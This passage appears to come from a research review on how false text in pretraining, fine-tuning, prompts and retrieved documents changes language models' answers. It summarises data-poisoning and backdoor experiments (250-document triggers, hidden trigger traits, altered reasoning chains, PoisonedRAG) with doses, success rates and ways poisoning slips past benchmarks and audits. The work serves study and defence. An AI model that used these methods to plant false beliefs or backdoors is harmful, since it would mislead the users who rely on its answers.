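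In 2023, Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 pages from one site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, but DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out. The model may also have trained on them without memorising them, so a model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data.

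DFRLab also could not get the model to reproduce any Glassbridge articles, as expected given the empty pages. The model did reproduce a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that Glassbridge sites had carried, but it may have learned the release from PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service that also published it.

A similar test works on commercial models whose training data is secret. Waight and colleagues selected 20-word phrases that were distinctive of Chinese state-coordinated media and gave several widely used models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web text. This suggests that they had probably trained on the material or copies of it, but the test cannot identify the source pages.

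Even perfect recitation of a text does not show that a model believes it. Given the start of an RT article, a good text predictor should continue it as RT would, just as it would continue a novel. To find out whether the article changed a belief, researchers would have to measure Δ on a direct question about the laboratories. They would also need a second model trained on the same data without the article, which nobody outside Meta can produce for Llama 3.1.

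## Training experiments: how much false text changes a model's answers

Researchers who train their own models can make the comparison that was impossible with Llama 3.1. They train one model on data that includes a known amount of false text, train a second model without that text as a control, and compare the two models' answers. The control's answers show which mistakes the first model would have made anyway.

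### False answers planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of belief manipulation in pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted dialogues made up 0.1% of those tokens and covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They then post-trained every model on clean data and tested each comparison with ten new questions. They counted the attack as successful if the model preferred the attacker's answer.

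After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The 100 million poisoned tokens, 0.1% of the training data, were split across 100 comparisons, so each comparison had only about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the data. Each million came from just 40 questions with short answers, so the same exchanges must have been repeated hundreds of times. A developer who removed duplicates would probably have deleted most of the copies.

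Zhang and colleagues also tried lower doses, but only for their gibberish backdoor, which survived post-training when the planted text was 0.001% of the data. They did not look for the smallest dose that changes a belief.

Alber, Oermann and colleagues tested how medical misinformation in training data affects a model's answers, in a paper that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. They planted 2,000 generated articles of vaccine misinformation in The Pile, a public training set that includes medical papers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens and that harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information, but an unpoisoned model makes mistakes too, so the increase is the better measure of the attack. When the team replaced more of the training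 data, the harm spread to medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover.

The effect is small, but it is directly relevant to what models believe. The attack used no trigger, and the training set contained plenty of reliable medical text.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that the poisoned models' scores were unchanged. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found much the same in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using a stricter control. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. On 14,042 exam questions from many subjects, the poisoned copy scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 points below the copy trained on true statements, a gap that chance could explain. Almost all of the loss therefore came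 from the extra training itself rather than from the statements being false.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate uses 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data because it assumes that the attacker has to control a fixed share of the training set.

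### 250 documents and a nonsense trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. As is usual, larger models received more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, regardless of the model's size. The attack worked on every model with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

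The planted documents in this experiment contained a made-up trigger followed by random tokens, and the trained models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. None of the documents made a false claim. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

In these runs the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, on a single model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still determined whether the model learned the backdoor, and the amount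 of clean data made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a backdoor in an agent's use of tools, based on 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model.

The share matters more for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupt. The damage D grew roughly as a power of the corrupt share ε:

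$$D \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Simple theory predicts an exponent of a = 2. Corrupt data moves the parameters away from their best values by an amount proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of that distance. A tenth as much corrupt data would therefore cause a hundredth of the added error. The exponents Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They also tested larger shares of corrupt data than most attack research does.

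The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. General quality is an average over all text, so it depends on the share of the text that is bad. But a backdoor is a single association, which a model can learn from a few hundred examples while the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

### Why a false claim may need more text

A few hundred documents may not be enough to plant a false belief, even though it is a narrow association, like the link between a made-up trigger and gibberish. The trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so every document that contains it continues with gibberish, however large the training set is. A false claim about vaccines has to outweigh true text about vaccines, and a larger training set contains more of that true text.

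Suppose an attacker plants k documents in a training set of N billion tokens, and each billion tokens contains r honest documents on the same point. The planted share of the text on that point is

$$s = \frac{k}{k + rN}$$

For a made-up trigger, r is zero, so s is 100% at any size. Now take a claim with k = 250 and r = 10. At 12 billion tokens, about the amount Souly and colleagues used to train a 600-million-parameter model, the training set contains 120 honest documents and s is 68%. At the 260 billion tokens they used for their largest model, it contains 2,600 honest documents and s is 9%. The attacker would then need about 5,400 documents to bring s back to 68%.

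In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, false answers were rare when s was 10%, but made up 27–33% of responses at 50% and most responses at 90%. If those rates carried over to pretraining, the same 250 documents would change many answers from a model trained on the small set and few from a model trained on the large one.

One of their results doesn't fit this pattern. The models' answers shifted further on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, although the models had presumably seen much more true text about the common facts in their original pretraining. That earlier text may offer little protection once new training begins. But the experiment did not vary how much true text the models had seen about each fact, and ordinary pretraining mixes true and false statements together.

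For some lies, r is also close to zero. Hardly any text contradicts a story about an obscure company or an event that never happened. In a data void like this, a false claim is almost like a made-up trigger, and a fixed number of documents might be enough at any scale.

### A test with brand preferences

Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in pretraining data, so their experiment helps test whether the 250-document result extends to beliefs. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of text per parameter. The planted text in each experiment favoured either Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. It consisted of 40 short questions and answers, repeated to reach the chosen amount. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the favoured brand the higher probability in 20 new examples per pair.

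A clean model of each size served as the control. The largest clean model favoured the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time, so it had almost no preference. The table shows by how many percentage points planted text raised that figure in models of the same size. Post-training used only example conversations, none of which were poisoned.

| Dose | Planted tokens (approximate) | Rise before post-training | Rise after post-training |
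|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The lowest dose is slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues planted, which were enough to make their models produce gibberish after the trigger. Here, the lowest dose raised a preference from 52.5% to 63.7%, and a hundred times as much text raised it only to 71.5%. After post-training, little of the effect was left at any dose. The remaining rise of two or three points didn't increase steadily with the dose, and it disappeared at this model size when Graf and colleagues removed the question-and-answer labels from the planted text. With three brand pairs and 20 test examples for each, such a small rise is weak evidence that any preference survived.

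These results also raise the estimate of how many attempts an attack through web comments would take. The earlier figure of 190,000 assumed that 250 documents were enough, but Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged about 50. Planting 520,000 tokens would require more than 10,000 such comments in the finished training set, or about eight million attempts at a success rate of 0.13%. The 11-point shift produced by that many tokens mostly vanished in post-training.

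The experiment can also help separate the effect of the number of planted tokens from the effect of their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares, but a small model at a high dose sometimes received about as many planted tokens as a large model at a tenth of that dose. If the share decided the outcome, the effect in these cases should be much weaker in the larger model.

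| Planted tokens (approximate) | Rise in the smaller model | Rise in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000–280,000 | 9.5 (65 million parameters, 0.01%) | 11.1 (709 million, 0.001%) |
| 520,000–600,000 | 16.0 (150 million, 0.01%) | 11.2 (1.3 billion, 0.001%) |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 18.6 (65 million, 0.1%) | 17.6 (709 million, 0.01%) |
| 5.2–6 million | 20.1 (150 million, 0.1%) | 18.7 (1.3 billion, 0.01%) |

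The effects are close in three of the four rows, despite the tenfold difference in share. So before post-training, the number of planted tokens predicts the result better than their share does. This extends part of Souly and colleagues' finding from triggers to preferences.

It is still a weak test of whether false text can compete with the truth. The clean models showed little preference between the brands, so the planted text did not have to overturn a settled answer. The web contains plenty of opinions favoring either Boeing or Airbus, but almost everything written about the height of Everest agrees. The larger models in the table are also about ten times the size of the smaller ones, so their faster learning may again have made up for the dilution. To settle the question for well-known facts, researchers would have to plant a fixed number of false documents and vary the amount of true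 text on the same fact, while keeping the model the same size.

Until someone does that, the 250-document figure is a reasonable guide to how much text it takes to plant a trigger, but not to how much it takes to change a model's beliefs. Alber and colleagues' estimate of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 may be too high, since it doesn't account for larger models learning from fewer examples. But the gibberish result alone is no reason to think that 250 would be enough.

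### From small models to large ones

All of these models are small compared with the ones people use. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, while commercial developers train on trillions. Whether the results apply to larger models depends on the stage of training.

Before post-training, larger models show little sign of resisting false text better than smaller ones. At the 0.1% dose, the planted preference rose by 19 to 21 points in all five models that Graf and colleagues tested. Churina and colleagues found similar rates of false answers in models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model had the highest rate, about 64%.

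Tian and Rizoiu tested a wider range of model sizes, continuing the pretraining of eight models with up to 48 billion parameters (the largest uses only 3 billion at a time). They trained each model on 1,000 false statements about each country's capital. In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time, regardless of size, but the training had much less effect on decisions that depended on the fact.

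With 500 statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but that preference had weakened. In the smallest model, the true answer's average lead in log-probability per token fell from 18.4 to 0.15, so the model was close to preferring the false answer even for the facts it still got right.

These figures probably overstate the effect that the same number of false statements would have in ordinary pretraining, because the statements came at the end of training and the added text about those countries never named the true capital. A developer could create similar conditions by updating a finished model with recent web pages, since those pages may contain little about an old fact apart from the many false statements a campaign is publishing.

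The evidence about post-training is harder to extrapolate to larger models. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models mostly kept a smaller share of the planted preference after post-training. If that trend continued, the largest commercial models would lose nearly all of it. But Zhang and colleagues still found planted beliefs in post-trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they saw no clear relation between a model's size and its vulnerability to planted beliefs. Their post-training was also more thorough than Graf and colleagues', since it used preferred answers as well as example conversations.

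The amount of planted text doesn't explain this disagreement. Graf and colleagues' largest model received up to 52 million tokens about one pair of brands, while Zhang and colleagues used roughly a million per comparison. The difference may come from the post-training data or from the planted conversations, which Zhang and colleagues wrote in the chat formats of five existing models. They also trained their own models on only about 5% of the text used for the full versions. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained one. Commercial developers do far more post-training than either team did, and neither result shows how much of a planted belief would survive it.

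### Poisoning in post-training

An attacker who can tamper with the post-training data doesn't have to get past this stage. That data is harder to tamper with than the open web, because companies often check it by hand. But some of it comes from outside contractors, and many smaller developers download example sets published by strangers.

Adding clean data may not weaken an attack, and can even strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. None of the examples contained any German, but every prompt included the same first name. The examples had no effect on their own. After they mixed in 100,000 clean examples without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never when it didn't.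 Training for longer on the 5,000 examples alone produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

The same thing happened with other traits. Clean examples raised a model's rate of adopting a nineteenth-century persona from 8% to 72%. In another experiment, the rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to 16%. In all these cases, the trait appeared mainly when the trigger was present.

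Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links the trait to the name only if the training data also includes clean examples of the same task without the name. If every example contains the name, the trait could just as well belong to the task. In a fixed set of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and zero when none or all were.

This complicates the question of whether the number of examples or their share of the data matters more, because the same 5,000 examples produced anything from no German to 72%, depending on what else was in the training data. It also means that a developer who tests a suspicious file by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

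Clarke and colleagues tested triggered traits and did not plant false claims. If a planted falsehood had no trigger, clean text on the same subject would contain the truth, so it should weaken the planted belief. With a backdoor, clean data helps hide the behaviour, as *SilentCall* also found. Of 36 models that acquired the *SilentCall* backdoor from training sets with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

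An attacker can poison training examples while leaving their answers correct. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on published collections of worked solutions, the most popular of which are downloaded tens of thousands of times a month. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in such examples but kept the questions and the correct final answers. They tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on subjects that the training examples did not cover. For instance, altered chemistry solutions could lead a model to recommend a particular product when someone asked about online privacy. Other versions introduced conceptual errors or security flaws in code.

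The poisoned models also scored 10–15% higher on three reasoning benchmarks, probably because the worked solutions were still good training material. A developer who checked the collection's final answers and the model's benchmark scores would have found correct answers and an apparently better model.

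## Tests of depth: whether a model relies on what it repeats

A false answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model holds the false claim, because a model can repeat a claim without relying on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, showed this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that certain false claims were true. The model kept up the pretence when they asked about the claims directly, but much less often when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it was also more likely to abandon the claims than a model trained on them.

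Most of the training experiments described so far measured only which of two answers a model prefers, so they could not have detected whether the model relies on that answer or only repeats it.

### One false claim through three tests

Slocum and colleagues test whether a model uses a planted claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles those of known truths. One of the 24 planted claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), though the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

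The researchers planted each claim by synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The target was usually Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

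To test whether the model relied on the false claim about baking temperature, the researchers gave it tasks that depend on the temperature but don't ask about it. They requested code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. Across the 24 claims, the trained models usually gave answers that fitted the false version. Training on a false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The effect on practical tasks was weaker for claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge, including the cake claim.

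Slocum and colleagues challenged the trained models in three ways. They told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a passage, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The models mostly kept to the planted claims, often countering with details from the synthetic documents. The researchers also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer, but this made little difference across the six claims they tried. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still the planted 450°F. The model switched between the false and true claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

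Challenging the models with a simulated web search result containing a detailed account of the truth did make them give the false answer much less often. But a search result with a detailed false account moved an untrained model about as far toward the false answer, so the effect mainly reflects how readily models follow retrieved text.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier of the model's internal activity, on ordinary facts and then applied it to the planted claims. The probe mostly classified the planted claims as true and the real facts they had replaced as false, except when the planted claims contradicted basic knowledge.

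They then trained a stricter probe to catch planted falsehoods. To stop it from just recognising synthetic text, they planted 20 true claims by the same method alongside 20 false ones. The probe caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about slightly earlier events. It partly relied on signs of surprise, and the synthetic documents used words like "unexpected" far more than ordinary web pages do, so detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

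### Prompts, edits and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues ran the same tests on two other methods. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each claim and kept the most effective set. For direct editing, they changed selected weights (the model's parameters) to link a subject, such as cake baking, to a new fact.

Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks, and the ordinary probe classed most of them as true, but the models often abandoned the claims when challenged. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers showed each model a passage repeating the claim and said the passage came from a model with false beliefs. The prompted model replied that 59% had voted against the amendment. The model trained on synthetic documents raised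 a minor objection about whether an abortion ban was still blocked, but repeated that the amendment had passed.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. It often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged, perhaps because editing methods work best on single sentences and these claims came with a supporting story.

Even training on synthetic documents was less effective at instilling claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Before any training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false answer relative to the true one. This predicted the later results fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

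### What the documents need to have in common

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted one another, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing. They then had a model revise the documents in different ways. Making them agree with the underlying story, or state it more directly, greatly strengthened belief in the planted claim, while making them look more realistic helped much less.

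In a separate experiment, it made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the claim on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Even a notice at the top of every document saying that it was false weakened only the claims that contradict basic knowledge.

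This suggests that a developer can't count on a model to discount disreputable sources during training. But all the synthetic documents for a claim agreed with one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether credibility would matter if reputable and disreputable sources disagreed.

On direct questions, 40,000 rewordings of one summary worked about as well as 40,000 documents of many kinds. But the varied documents were much better at making the model use the claim elsewhere. Repetition can therefore change a model's answer without making the model rely on the claim.

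These experiments are a poor guide to how easily an outsider could plant a claim through the web, because half of the training documents were about one claim and the training came after the model had been trained as an assistant. The false answers typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

### Sudden flips in late layers

Churina and colleagues studied how models come to prefer false answers during continual pretraining. As the share of false passages increased, false answers rose from 5–9% of responses to more than 55%. Roughly 25–35% of responses matched neither the true nor the false answer, and that share changed little, so the false answers mostly replaced true ones and the models did not become noticeably less decisive.

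A model's preferences often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. When every passage was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. A good result partway through an update therefore gives little assurance about the finished model.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the activity at each layer into a provisional preference between two answers. Churina and colleagues found that when at least half the passages were false, the shift toward the false answer was concentrated in layers 25 to 36, at the end of the network. Copying internal activity from a clean model into the poisoned one reversed up to 56.8% of these shifts. In the other cases, the rest of the poisoned network still produced the false preference.

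Slocum and colleagues found signs of planted claims earlier, at layer 35 of Llama's 80. Their documents built a detailed story around each claim, which may have changed more of the network than short passages with a single wrong answer. The methods also differ. Any model tends to form provisional preferences between answers in its late layers, so a method that measures those preferences will tend to make a change look late.

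### From answers to decisions

Tian and Rizoiu tested how far a planted answer affects choices that depend on it. The eight models they had trained on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, played a guessing game, as did matching models trained on true statements.

The game has eight cards, each with the name of a city. One is the true capital and another is the planted one. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. The program then picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees all eight cards together, and none of its training mentions the game.

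A model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France would lead the program to Berlin every time. That rarely happened:

| Model | False answer to direct questions | Planted card chosen after true training | Planted card chosen after false training | Correct card chosen (true training → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
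| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the choice of the planted card by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points.

The game's rules don't explain the small effect. Four of the seven questions separate the true card from the planted one, and the planted card normally beats the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it. If each answer favours it independently with probability q, the chance of that is

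$$P = 4q^3(1-q) + q^4$$

On a single yes-or-no question of this kind, the smallest model favoured the planted side 42.4% of the time after false training and about 28% after true training, so the effect was already only about 14 points. From these rates, the formula gives about 21% and 7%, close to the measured 21.3% and 6.9%. When the same model could choose directly from eight names, it picked the planted capital 94.5% of the time.

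Training on false claims also caused mistakes with no obvious link to the planted answer. Some of a model's answers fitted Paris and others fitted Berlin, and the combination could match a third city. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the planted card only 10.3 points more often.

The training text probably explains some of the gap between the models' answers and their choices. The smaller Qwen models, whose training Tian and Rizoiu describe in most detail, learned from false statements written as short sentences in five fixed patterns. In the experiments with synthetic documents, this kind of repetition changed direct answers but carried over poorly to other tasks. More varied text might have had a greater effect on the models' choices in the game.

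A poisoned model can also reach the right answer without using the planted fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked models poisoned with false capitals for the currency or continent of a country's capital. One model, asked about the currency of Chile's capital, correctly answered "Chilean peso". When told to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions, the models gave an answer that fitted the planted city 63 times when told to name the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone. The model in the Chile example had evidently learned the country's currency separately from its capital, so the false capital changed its answer only when it wrote the capital down.

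### A bushfire story without its number

The capital experiments planted a single word. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a small Qwen model on a real piece of misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people over fire offences and had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as the arrest of more than 180 arsonists.

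The researchers trained one group of models on passages based on the posts, a second on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. Each group had three separately trained models, and each model answered the same 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false passages included the story of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on corrected versions and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers responded to prompts that didn't mention arson.

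Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so an audit that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15 answers.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that changed either the number or the wording, to separate their effects. Passages describing "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 7 of 12 answers even when they gave the correct count of 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave the wrong count of 183. Passages describing criminal charges never led to it, even with the wrong count. The samples are small and cover only one story, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three models trained for each condition.

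The false number appeared less often as training continued, but decisions based on the replies did not improve. Between an early and a late checkpoint, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. The researchers compared every reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, to imitate a decision that depends on whether the count is high. Because many models now gave 133, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. These decisions are weaker evidence than the written answers, since models trained on neutral text also made 68 wrong decisions out of 96.

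### Retraining on the truth

Further training that left out the affected countries did not remove the false capitals. In one experiment, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. But the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested slowly weakened under further training on clean text.

Training on the true capitals restored the answers to direct questions, but in one experiment performance in the game fell to about chance. Tian and Rizoiu had replaced every true statement about certain capitals with a false one and then retrained the models on the truth. The retrained models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. Before this retraining, the program had picked the correct card on 81–94% of the boards, even though the models had learned false capitals. Afterwards it picked the correct card on only 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.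 Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining.

The models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions. They answered "true" 50.1% of the time when that was correct and 49.0% of the time when it wasn't. The program picked a planted card on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false capitals were not still determining the choices. The evidence comes from three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the cause of the lost ability is unknown.

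The damage was much smaller when the original training had included true statements alongside the false ones. In that case, retraining brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. In tests with Llama and Gemma, models that had never seen the false statements also lost the ability to make similar decisions, so retraining itself can cause this kind of damage.

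### Claims placed in a prompt

A claim in a prompt usually has a shallow effect, but training can deepen it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce one model that would treat any claim in a special field of its prompt as something it already knew, so that they could test AI systems under false beliefs without training a new model for each belief.

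Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special field. They then put new claims in the field and asked the model about them. A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and success rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

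When a user pushed back and gave the model two chances to retract the claim, the model stood by it more often than an ordinary prompted model did, but less often than a model trained on that particular claim.

The trained model still sometimes cited the prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of training that rewarded it for using the claim without citing the prompt. The success rate rose, and on some tests it matched the rate of models trained on a single claim. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of success, and a model could earn it either by relying on the claim or merely by no longer saying where the claim came from. Because the measure doesn't distinguish between these, it is less trustworthy after such training than before.

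They therefore also measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's internal activity as it answered, which they had not rewarded. In the original model, these words surfaced much more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. After training, the words surfaced about as often for a false claim as for a true one. This suggests that the model no longer treated the claim as false, but the researchers had calibrated their method on the original model, and it may work less well on a retrained one.

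Developers face the same problem if they correct a model by training it on their own audit questions. In the capital experiment, models retrained on the truth passed nearly every direct comparison but could no longer play the game.

### What a direct question can miss

A wrong answer to a direct question doesn't show how much harm a false claim will do elsewhere. All eight poisoned models in the capital experiment failed nearly every direct question, but training on the false claim shifted the smallest Qwen model's choices eight times as much as Llama 3.1's. No one could have predicted this difference from the direct-question scores.

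A model can also answer a direct question correctly but still act on the planted falsehood in another task. After only 500 false statements per capital, the smallest Qwen model still passed the direct test in 15 of 33 cases. False training changed its choice from the true card to the planted one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards came from the 15 cases it had passed. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only about three boards.

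The result can also depend on how the auditor asks. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model on false statements about 12 capitals. It gave the false capital in 6 of 12 replies when they asked for a city, and in 11 of 12 when they asked for a sentence. In 10 of these 17 false replies, the model gave the true capital a higher probability score than the planted one, so a test like Δ would have passed the model. They found no case in which a model stated the truth while scoring the falsehood higher.

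An auditor would learn more by requesting the kind of briefing or decision that users will ask for. The auditor also needs to compare the result with that of a model trained similarly but without the false text. Without that comparison, an auditor in the bushfire study could have blamed the Facebook posts for all 86 wrong decisions, even though the models trained on neutral text made 68.

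## Retrieval experiments: false documents found at the moment of answering

In a retrieval attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and tries to get a false document into the text it reads while answering. Experiments on these attacks need no training runs, so researchers can test many models, including commercial ones.

### Two conditions for a planted document

A system with retrieval turns the user's question into one or more searches. A search engine ranks the documents in its index, and the system selects the first few, often only five or ten. It may use each page in full or only the snippet, the line or two shown under a link in search results. The model then writes its answer from this text and what it learned in training.

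In a private collection, such as a company's files, a program called a retriever usually does the ranking. It converts the question Q and every text T into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the meanings are similar. It then gives each text a score:

$$S(Q,T) = \text{sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

Here f_Q converts the question, f_T converts the text, and sim measures how close the results are. The model receives the texts with the highest scores. The score depends only on how well a text matches the question, so a false text can score as high as a true one.

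Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions from this process. The system has to retrieve the planted text for the question, and the text has to lead the model to the false answer. Leaving aside mistakes the model would have made anyway, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

One experiment, using a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, tested texts that either matched the question or made the false claim, but not both. The system always retrieved the texts that matched the question but made no claim, and gave the false answer to only 3% of questions. It retrieved 48% of the texts that made the false claim without being adapted to the question, and gave the false answer to 69% of questions. With texts designed to do both, it gave the false answer to 97% of questions.

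### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* is the founding experiment on this kind of attack. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved text.) Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, each with a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five short texts in the collection to support each wrong answer. The simulated attacker could not see the collection or query the retriever or the model.

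With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three sets. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Without the attack, the system answered 70–83% of questions correctly.

The size of the collection made little difference. In a larger one, with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94–100% of the time. The share of the model's reading that the attacker controlled mattered much more. The system read only five texts per question, and 89–100% of those were planted. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five were planted:

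| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When only one of the five texts given to the system was planted, the attack still succeeded about half the time. The other four were just the closest matches in the collection, and some may not have contained the answer. When the system was given 50 texts, five of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports that a specially designed text can still outperform earlier attacks.

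The model's instructions also helped the attacker. Zou and colleagues told it to answer from the retrieved texts and to reply "I don't know" if they did not contain the answer, so using its own knowledge instead of the planted texts would have violated those instructions.

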